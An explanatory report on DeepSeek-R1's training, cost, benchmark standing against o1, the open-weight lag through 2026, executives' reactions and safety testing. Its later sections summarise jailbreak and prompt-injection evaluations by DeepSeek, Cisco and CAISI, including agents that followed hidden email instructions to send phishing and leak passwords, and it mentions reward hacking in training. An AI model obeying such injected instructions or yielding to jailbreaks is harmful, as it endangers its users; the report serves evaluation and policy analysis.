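# DeepSeek-R1 and the risk posture of frontier AI developers, 2025 to 2026

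## What did DeepSeek release, and how close was it to the best American models?

The Chinese company DeepSeek, an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released the large language model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scored about as well on several tests of mathematics and programming as o1, the most advanced model of its type that OpenAI was then selling. Anyone could download R1 and run it without paying DeepSeek.

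The release matters for AI safety because it may have changed how the leading American developers behave. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the best available level of capability, and the American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A close rival gives these companies a reason to cut back on careful testing and strong safeguards, which take time and money, and also a reason to guard their own models more closely. The strength of both reasons depends on how close DeepSeek had come to the best American models and how little it had spent.

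### Open weights and reasoning models

A language model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers so anyone can download, run and modify the model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code. DeepSeek's announcement describes R1 as fully open-source, but the company did not publish the model's training data. This is normal for open releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable ones and found that none supplied the information about data that the standard definition of open source requires.

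OpenAI keeps o1's weights on its own computers and sells access to the model, so it can refuse requests, watch for misuse or withdraw o1. DeepSeek has no such control over a copy of R1 on someone else's machine.

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that allows commercial use, and invited users to distil it, which means training another, usually weaker, model on its outputs. Reports soon circulated that DeepSeek had itself distilled Western models. To use R1 on DeepSeek's computers, customers paid $0.55 per million tokens of input, or $0.14 if DeepSeek had recently processed the same text, and $2.19 per million tokens of output. A token is a word or part of one, so an answer of 10,000 tokens, or several thousand words, cost about two cents.

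R1 is a reasoning model, which means that DeepSeek trained it to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This makes its responses longer and uses more computation for each question, but it lets the model try an approach, correct a mistake and start again. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models to the public with o1-preview in September 2024, but it showed users only the final answer, while R1 showed the whole chain. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, suspected that showing the chain was one of the main reasons R1 drew so much attention.

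### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, a model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the network into many small sub-networks and sends each token to a few of them, which saves most of the computation a model of that size would otherwise need. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

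Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, went straight to reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. They at first skipped the usual step of training the model to imitate many worked solutions, because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what it could find on its own. They named the resulting model R1-Zero.

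To score a mathematics problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that put the reasoning and the final answer in their proper places. No one graded the reasoning itself. The team avoided using a second neural network as the judge, because in large-scale training a model tends to find answers that score well with such a judge without being good, a failure known as reward hacking.

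The model wrote sixteen answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared them with one another. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then pushes the model towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time, which is one reason a strong base model matters.

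Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 papers of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer as it improved, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. But R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a thought. Guo and colleagues therefore built R1 from V3 in four further stages:

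1. They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning. R1-Zero had produced the raw material, and V3 and human annotators cleaned it up.
2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, now with a bonus for staying in one language.
3. They had the resulting model answer a large set of problems, kept about 600,000 good answers, added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned on the whole collection.
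4. They ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which combined the rule-based rewards with learned judges of helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the judges only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, since longer use led to reward hacking.

Most of the mathematical ability was there before any of these stages. The AIME score fell to 59.0% after the first one, recovered, and ended at 79.8%, less than two points above R1-Zero. On graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero did better than the finished R1 (75.8% against 71.5%). The later stages mainly improved readability and general usefulness. This made the published recipe more significant for competitors, because the part that produced the reasoning needed few human examples. It required a good base model, a stock of problems with checkable answers, and computing time.

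### R1 against o1

DeepSeek's paper compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. The scores are percentages, except for Codeforces, which uses a rating system like the one in chess.

| | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | |
| AIME 2024 (school competition) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| **Coding** | | |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 2029 | 2061 |
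| LiveCodeBench (recent contest problems) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| **Science and facts** | | |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| **Weights** | Downloadable, MIT licence | Not released |

The first rows are ties. The 2024 AIME has thirty problems, so a difference of 0.6 points is about a fifth of one problem. Further down, o1 was clearly ahead on science, one of the coding tests and factual knowledge. The two columns also come from different sources, because Guo and colleagues could not easily access o1 from mainland China and copied the scores OpenAI had reported.

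This table shows "near-parity" if the term means only performance close to the best rival on stated tests at a stated date. R1 did best on tasks where a program can check the answer, which is what its training had rewarded. On repairing real software, both reasoning models were slightly behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model without the extra reasoning stage, which scored 50.8% there but 16.0% on the AIME. Human judges rated R1 higher than its scores on factual questions might suggest. On 24 January 2025, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the ranking corrected for length and formatting on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers.

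OpenAI had already announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024, though it did not release the full model until April 2025. R1 came close to the models American companies were selling, but those companies had better ones they had not yet released.

### The "$6 million" figure

Much of the astonishment was about cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month before R1's release, gives a figure of $5.576 million for training V3, R1's base model. This assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour for 2,788,000 chip-hours: 2,664,000 for the main training, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for the finishing stages.

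The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of a leading AI chip that US export controls allowed China to buy until October 2023. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, so the whole run took about eight weeks.

A later version of the R1 paper reports that R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, the fine-tuning data 5,000 and R1 itself 41,000, which comes to $294,000 at the same rental price. Going from V3 to R1 therefore added about 5% to the cost of V3, bringing the total to $5.87 million by this way of counting.

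DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.8 million chip-hours for training V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tests it against standard formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the computation it needs, which predict about 2.5 million. This doesn't prove the figure, because outsiders can verify the model's size but not the amount of text used to train it. The paper's dollar estimate, $2.9 million, is lower than DeepSeek's, almost entirely because it assumes a lower price per chip-hour. V3 needed remarkably little computation for its performance. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that performed no better but took 30.84 million hours on superior chips, eleven times as many.

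The published figure covers the cost of one training run, and it was a mistake to read it as the cost of catching up. The V3 report itself excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also omits salaries, and the $2 rent is notional because DeepSeek did not rent its machines, as the trade outlet DatacenterDynamics pointed out. Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that the company had about 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth around $1 billion. If so, the run that produced V3 used about 4% of them. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

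### Amodei's arithmetic

Even taken at face value, the $5.6 million did not surprise Amodei, whose essay went on to argue for stricter export controls. He reasoned that the cost of training a model of given quality had been falling about fourfold a year. V3 arrived roughly a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o were trained, so a model as good as those should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was also somewhat weaker, by an amount that Amodei put at a factor of two in training cost. With a fourfold reduction for the year and a twofold reduction for quality, a model like V3 would have been exactly on trend at an eighth of the training cost of the American ones.

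Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million. If Sonnet cost less than that, V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted, which is what Amodei meant by calling DeepSeek "on-trend at best".

However, the conclusion depends on Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly rate and on Sonnet's training cost, which only Anthropic knows. The measured rate in the essay, from a 2020 paper, is 1.68 times a year and covers only better algorithms. At that rate, the trend would predict that costs fell by a factor of only about 3.4, and V3 would have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than $19 million to train. Amodei had reasons to expect a faster rate, since the 2020 figure leaves out better hardware and progress had probably sped up.

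Amodei also estimated that DeepSeek had produced a model close to American ones 7 to 10 months older. A later comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis supports this. It combined four tests into one score, and V3 got 94.1, almost level with GPT-4o's 95.5. GPT-4o had come out in May 2024, seven months before V3.

The interval was shorter for R1. Amodei's explanation was that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still brought large gains, so for a while any company with a strong base model could make a good reasoning model. He guessed that R1 had been very cheap to produce once V3 existed, and the $294,000 cost that DeepSeek later reported supports this. He also predicted that this opportunity would end as everyone spent more.

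Shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17% on 27 January 2025 as investors reacted to the news about DeepSeek. Amodei found the reaction baffling because developers had so far spent every saving on training better models.

### The gap from 2025 to 2026

Whether R1 was a one-off or the start of a pattern depends on the models that came after it. Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model trails by how long ago the best closed model reached the same level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat the open-weight model's score on a composite index of many tests and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

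By this method R1 was 130 days behind, the time between the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and R1's release on 20 January 2025. Raschka's index places R1 no higher than o1-preview, while DeepSeek's own table shows it roughly level with the finished o1. The method's estimates also change in jumps, so a slightly higher score might have put R1 above o1-preview and cut its lag to a few weeks.

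The choice of tests makes a larger difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide to ability on new problems. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. But Raschka's numbers show smaller gaps than R1's for Llama 3.1 405B, which was only 71 days behind in July 2024, and for two 2026 models from the Chinese company Moonshot.

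The US government does its own testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In 2025 NIST reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones, and in November of that year CAISI found the same of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about 8 months behind the best American models.

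CAISI borrowed its method from how school exams are scored. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success, p = σ(θ − δ), depends only on the difference between them, where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. Fitting this formula to results on 16 benchmarks puts 35 models on a single scale. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task.

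On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only about two months behind. It scored 90% on the public GPQA Diamond test, against 96% for GPT-5.5. On a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI works for a government that regards China as an adversary in AI, so readers might suspect it of picking tests on which V4 did badly, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results. V4's weaker showing on the private test is also a reason to read DeepSeek's table for R1 with some caution.

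Other estimates are lower. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of four months from January 2026, and another of its analyses found three. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time. For cyber skills, Barry of Epoch AI found a longer lag of six to seven months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares closed models with the leading open-weight model of autumn 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

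On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model on Raschka's index was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, and the lag grows until the next release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. In late 2026 the lag is about three months on a broad index and six months or more on cyber skills, where misuse is a particular worry. The lag was about the same when R1 appeared. R1 was an early example of a lasting pattern in which a model similar to whatever a leading developer sells will probably be free to download within a year. These figures exclude the stronger models that developers have not released.

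### What counts as a change in risk posture

That condition can give a developer less reason to withhold a model, or more reason to secure it. Withholding a model protects the public less if a comparable one is already free to download, and a stolen model or leaked method is worth more to the thief if a rival is only months behind.

A developer's risk posture consists of its assessment of a risk, the amount of that risk it accepts, and the controls it applies, any of which can change without the others. For example, a company might judge that its next model could help an amateur make a pathogen, decide to tolerate only a very small chance of this, and install filters that block requests for such help.

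A change is a tightening if the conditions or controls become stricter. For example, a company that let any engineer copy a model's weights might start requiring a second person's approval. A change is a loosening if the conditions or controls become weaker, as when a company that used to give outside testers four weeks with each new model gives them one. It is a change of wording if only the language changes, as when a company renames its "high" risk category "severe" but the same test results still lead to the same safeguards.

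A permission to drop a safeguard if a competitor does so counts as a condition on that safeguard. A company loosens its risk posture when it adds such a permission to its policy, even if it never drops the safeguard.

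## What did the developers say in public about R1?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to R1 on the night of Monday 27 January 2025, a week after its release. Technology shares had lost almost $1 trillion in value that day. The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* reported that Altman praised R1 on the social network X, particularly for its price, and wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". He promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models and added, "we will pull up some releases", meaning it would bring them forward. This matters for safety because a model released sooner may get less testing. Altman also wrote that computing power now mattered more than ever to OpenAI's mission.

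Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek around the same time and wrote that its researchers had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Few people outside OpenAI could have made that comparison, because the company had not published o1's training method. Chen also thought the public reaction was "somewhat overblown", especially about cost, and argued that reducing the cost of running a model and improving its capabilities were increasingly separate problems.

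On 31 January Altman and five colleagues answered questions on Reddit. One user asked how DeepSeek changed OpenAI's plans for future models. Altman replied that R1 was very good and that OpenAI would stay ahead, though with "less of a lead" than before.

In his best-known answer from that session, to a different question, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the highest priority. The user had asked whether OpenAI would release some model weights and publish some research, according to VICE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They’ve ‘Been on the Wrong Side of History’*. Neither the question nor the answer mentioned DeepSeek, though a headline in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked the answer to the "DeepSeek shock".

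### Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft

Amodei published his essay in the same week as Altman's posts. He thought many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership in AI were "greatly overstated", but he considered export controls even more important than he had a week earlier. He supported the controls because he was worried about 2026 and 2027, when he expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips. If China could get those chips, it and the United States would both have such AI, and China might devote more of its talent and money to military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies might take a lasting lead, because AI systems can help build better ones. Amodei did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but he wrote that they were "beholden to an authoritarian government".

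Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not mention DeepSeek in his opening remarks to investors on 29 January. Later in the call, he credited DeepSeek with "a number of novel things" and said he hoped to build some of its advances into Meta's systems, Fortune (2025) reported. He expected one open-source standard to prevail worldwide and said that "for our national advantage, it's important that it's an American standard". Meta already published the weights of its Llama models, and Zuckerberg said the news had "only strengthened our conviction" that this was right, The Stack reported. He also thought it was probably too early to have a strong opinion on what R1 meant for Meta.

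Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors on the same day that DeepSeek had "some real innovations" and that falling costs were good news for a company that sells cloud computing and PC software (CRN, *Microsoft Q2 2025 Earnings*). He also announced that R1 had "launched today" in the catalogue of models for Microsoft's cloud customers, according to the company's transcript of the call (Microsoft, 2025).

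Earlier that day, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) had reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group had obtained OpenAI data without permission. According to the report, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data in autumn 2024 through OpenAI's API, the paid interface that lets other companies' software use its models. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. Microsoft declined to comment.

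Microsoft could sell access to R1 without settling that question. The MIT licence let it run the model on its own machines without DeepSeek's agreement, and customers who wanted R1 could have got it elsewhere. Still, the launch suggests that Microsoft saw the matter as a possible breach of OpenAI's terms rather than a reason to withhold R1 from the public. Microsoft wrote in its announcement, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*, that R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming", which means deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Nadella described this testing as automated, and it can't have taken long, since R1 had been out for nine days. A filter for harmful content was on by default, but customers could opt out.

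### What the statements treated as at stake

The table sorts nine statements by what the speaker treated as important about R1 or the contest with China. "Danger to the public" means harm from misuse of AI or from AI that escapes control. A foreign government's military strength counts as national security. The table omits Altman's answer about open source because it did not concern R1. It also omits Google, but this does not mean that Google's executives were silent.

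| Statement | Capability | Cost | Competition | National security or advantage | Danger to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman on X, 27 January | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Chen on X, late January | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| OpenAI on distillation, by 29 January | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Nadella to investors, 29 January | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Microsoft's launch of R1, 29 January | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
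| Zuckerberg to investors, 29 January | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Amodei's essay, late January | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Altman on Reddit, 31 January | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Amodei to ChinaTalk, early February | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only one of the nine statements mentions danger to the public. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, Amodei said that a DeepSeek model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models give out information useful in making biological weapons. He urged DeepSeek to take concerns about the autonomy of AI systems seriously. Microsoft's launch announcement could also be counted because it mentioned safety testing and filters, but it presented them as selling points and didn't name any harm.

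The count is weak evidence of what these companies believed in private. A short post on X leaves out most things, and investors on an earnings call ask mainly about money. But Amodei's essay was long and dealt with the consequences of AI smarter than almost all humans, yet the danger he described was still Chinese power.

Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* quotes Amodei connecting the two concerns in the interview. One government can bind all Western developers by the same law, which would let them slow down together. Amodei did not think this was possible between the United States and China, so he expected the two countries to race. He proposed using export controls to "create a margin between us and China" while also guarding against the dangers of American companies' own systems, though he conceded that this might be futile. On this view, a close Chinese rival is a safety problem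 because American companies lose the time that a lead would have given them. The argument works only if the leading companies use their lead to work on safety, but Altman's first response to a smaller lead was to promise earlier releases.

### How OpenAI's description of DeepSeek changed

OpenAI's public comments on R1 were entirely welcoming for about a day. On Tuesday 28 January, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but gave no details. OpenAI responded that groups in China were actively trying to replicate advanced American models, and that it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models".

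The activity behind this suspicion dated from the previous autumn, so the main change between Monday and Wednesday was that the suspicion became public. The suspicion does not necessarily contradict Chen, because a company can work out a training method independently and still train on a rival's outputs.

In March 2025 OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled" in a submission to the US government. This is a stronger claim than Amodei's "beholden". Every company in China has to obey Chinese law, but a state-controlled company is one the government owns or directs. OpenAI's January statements contained no evidence that this was true of DeepSeek. Transformer noted that by early February security researchers suspected a link between DeepSeek and China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company. Such a link might justify worry about users' data, but it would not establish who runs DeepSeek.

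OpenAI staff continued to describe R1 as a surprise. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's ties with military and intelligence officials, said at a conference in June 2025 that DeepSeek had stunned both government and industry.

In January 2026, shortly before the anniversary of R1, OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team published a short assessment called "DeepSeek at 1". The full text, reproduced in NetEase's *OpenAI 内部报告*, introduces a list of what OpenAI knew, "subject to change – or even another seismic shock like DeepSeek's first release brought". The team added that any such shock could come from hardware. The Star's headline, *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China*, overstates the assessment by presenting a caution about the limits of forecasting as a prediction.

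In the rest of the assessment, the team was fairly calm about capability. It wrote that American models still led, especially in science and complex reasoning, and that China's progress in 2025 had been uneven because export controls limited its computing power. The team saw a more decisive change in how widely people used Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-source models rose from 1.2% of weekly activity to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025. The team described another Chinese developer, Z.ai, as "state-backed", but did not describe DeepSeek as "state-backed" or "state-controlled".

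This description came with more evidence than any other from OpenAI, and its tone was milder than in March. DeepSeek's next major model, V4, did not cause a shock like R1's and still trailed the best American models in CAISI's tests. It also did not show that China could do without American hardware, since the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considered it likely that DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. In February 2026 Altman told the broadcaster CNBC that the progress of Chinese technology companies was "remarkable" and in some areas near the frontier, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026). OpenAI's language was therefore harshest when the company was asking the government for something, and did not harden steadily.

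### Old positions and new ones

Much of what executives said about R1 repeated views they already held. A few weeks before R1 came out, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, had argued for stricter export controls in an article. After R1, Amodei made the argument again, but he also had to answer some people who took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed.

Nadella also presented falling costs as a trend that predated R1. He told investors that each new generation of hardware typically more than doubled the performance Microsoft got for its money when running models, and that better software improved it more than tenfold with each generation of models. He expected cheaper AI to increase demand "exponentially", which was a reason to keep building data centres. Zuckerberg had also supported open models before R1, as Meta's Llama releases show.

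It is harder to tell whether R1 prompted the emphasis on an American standard, because DeepSeek released R1 on the day of President Trump's inauguration. Without mentioning DeepSeek, Zuckerberg used his opening remarks on 29 January to praise an administration that "prioritizes American technology winning". A company that wanted to please the new government would have had reason to talk this way even without R1.

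Altman's answers on Reddit departed most clearly from OpenAI's earlier positions. In one he conceded that OpenAI's lead would be smaller than in previous years. In the other he questioned its policy of not releasing the weights of its language models. It had last released a language model's weights in 2019, with GPT-2.

### Information or persuasion

There is some reason to take the statements at face value. Altman admitted to a smaller lead while OpenAI was reportedly preparing one of the largest financing rounds in history, as TechCrunch noted in a report quoted by Slashdot's *Sam Altman*. A company seeking investors gains little from that admission. OpenAI also later acted in line with his remark about open source. In August 2025 it released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which State of AI describes as close to OpenAI's o4-mini in reasoning. R1 was not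 necessarily the reason. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's change of heart had broader causes, including business customers who wanted the flexibility of open models.

The first reason to be sceptical of these statements is their audience. Nadella and Zuckerberg were speaking to shareholders two days after the sell-off, and Meta's shares rose as Zuckerberg spoke, according to The Star's *Meta sends mixed signals as quarterly sales beat estimates but outlook muted* (2025). Investors feared that cheap models would make huge spending on chips pointless, and Meta planned to spend $60–65 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2025. Altman's insistence on more computing power addressed the same fear. Chen's praise for DeepSeek also reminded OpenAI's researchers and potential recruits that OpenAI had done similar work first.

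Amodei's audience was in Washington, and stricter export controls would hold back one of Anthropic's competitors. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objected that he presented the military use of AI as a danger from China, even though OpenAI was already working with the American weapons company Anduril. Given Amodei's earlier article, it's unlikely that he invented the argument for the occasion, but Anthropic still had a commercial interest in stricter controls.

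The executives also drew different lessons from R1, and each lesson suited the speaker's company. Altman concluded that OpenAI needed more computing power, Nadella that customers would want more cloud services, Zuckerberg that Meta was right to publish its weights, and Amodei that the government should restrict chip sales. These conclusions are weak evidence that R1 changed anyone's mind. OpenAI's admission of a smaller lead and its promise of earlier releases are better evidence, because the admission was awkward for the company and outsiders could check the promise against its release dates.

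## How dangerous was R1 itself?

The danger R1 posed to the public depended on how readily it complied with harmful requests and on how much its help added to what people could already do with other available tools and models. A model can comply with every request and still add very little danger if its answers, such as instructions for picking locks, are already in library books. The added risk, called marginal risk, is much harder to measure than compliance, and most published tests of R1 measured only compliance.

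### Safeguards on a downloadable model

A company that sells access to a model can train it to refuse harmful requests and run separate filters that check each request and answer. The filters run on the company's computers, so people who download the weights do not get them. They do get the trained refusals, but these are part of the weights, which a user can change with further training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such training could compromise a public model's protections.

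CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) makes the same point about a later Chinese model. Users who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist cleverly worded prompts. Prompt-only tests therefore give a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

A new version of R1 that refused more requests would not help much, because anyone who preferred the old version could keep using it.

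### How often R1 complied

The later version of DeepSeek's R1 paper gives the most detailed figures. The team wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human judges on more than 95% of a sample. The team then combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

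| Share of answers judged unsafe | Asked directly | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1, weights only | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, weights only | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

R1 did only slightly worse than GPT-4o when asked directly (first column), but it gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o in the second column. Guo and colleagues concluded that R1's built-in safety was "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's, which is a fair description of the first column but not the second.

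DeepSeek's filter cut the jailbreak figure to 4.3%, mostly because R1 with the filter refused 87% of the jailbreak prompts. o1 also refused often, including half of the direct questions. DeepSeek's own service included the filter, but people who downloaded R1 got only the weights and had no filter unless they followed the paper's advice and added one.

DeepSeek reported that R1 gave unsafe answers to 86% of jailbreaks, and it is unlikely to have exaggerated the figure because it had an interest in good results. V3, which shares a base model with R1, gave unsafe answers to only 36% of the jailbreaks, which suggests that R1's extra training made it less resistant to them. DeepSeek did not test which part of the training caused the difference.

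### Cisco's test

Eleven days after R1's release, the technology company Cisco had published a more alarming result, in which an automatic jailbreaking program succeeded against R1 on all 50 harmful requests tested. Cisco's researchers and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania drew the requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400, and also ran the program against several other models. People checked the successful attacks. The whole assessment cost less than $50.

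SecurityWeek reported that 26% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1-preview, and between 36% and 96% succeeded against the remaining models. The o1-preview figure is consistent with Cisco's statement that o1 blocked a majority of the attacks. The 36% rate was for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. The 96% rate was for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*.

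Meta's model failed on 48 of Cisco's 50 requests (96%), two fewer than R1. CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”* pointed out that GPT-4o was not much better than R1 either. Cisco's results are stronger evidence that o1-preview and Claude were unusually resistant than that R1 was unusually weak.

Cisco, which sells a product for protecting AI systems, recommended in its report that businesses use third-party protections. It also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. Cisco's test could not establish this, because it did not compare versions of one model trained in different ways. DeepSeek's later comparison of V3 with R1 gives the idea some support, at least for the reasoning training.

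Cisco's researchers have since questioned this kind of score. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed frontier models with single prompts and with multi-turn conversations, and the models ranked differently under the two methods. They concluded that success rates from single prompts may not be enough to base safety decisions on.

### The US government's test

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the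 original R1 presumably did no better.

CAISI also tested the models as agents that used software tools to carry out tasks. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those based on the American models, and in a simulated environment they sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. This weakness mainly endangers the people and businesses that use R1. It would be a good reason for a company to avoid the model, but it does not make R1 more useful to a criminal.

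The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to read it carefully. CAISI was more cautious and warned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", MeriTalk reported. The comparison also slightly favoured the American side, because gpt-oss came out more than two months after R1-0528. But CAISI's 94% is close to the 86% that DeepSeek measured for the original R1. DeepSeek and CAISI had opposite interests in the result, and both found that a jailbreak defeated the model's refusals most of the time.

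### Whether R1's answers were dangerous

An answer that these tests count as unsafe may not be dangerous. DeepSeek's questions covered marital ethics as well as terrorism. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted song lyrics, and Guo and colleagues found that R1 did especially badly on questions of that type.

Anthropic's tests on biological weapons, in which DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other, were narrower. Amodei told Schneider, ChinaTalk's interviewer, in early February 2025 that the tests check whether a model can produce information that can't be found on Google or easily found in textbooks. This comes closer to measuring marginal risk, because it compares what the model provides with what a determined person could find without it. He said DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating such information. He did not say how many questions Anthropic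 had asked or give scores for other models.

In the same answer, Amodei said he did not think that "today's models are literally dangerous in this way", but he thought they might become so later in 2025 or in 2026. He also told Schneider that a model's power mattered far more than whether its weights were public. He did not want China to get a very powerful model by theft or by open release, but he said a weaker one was "not concerning either way".

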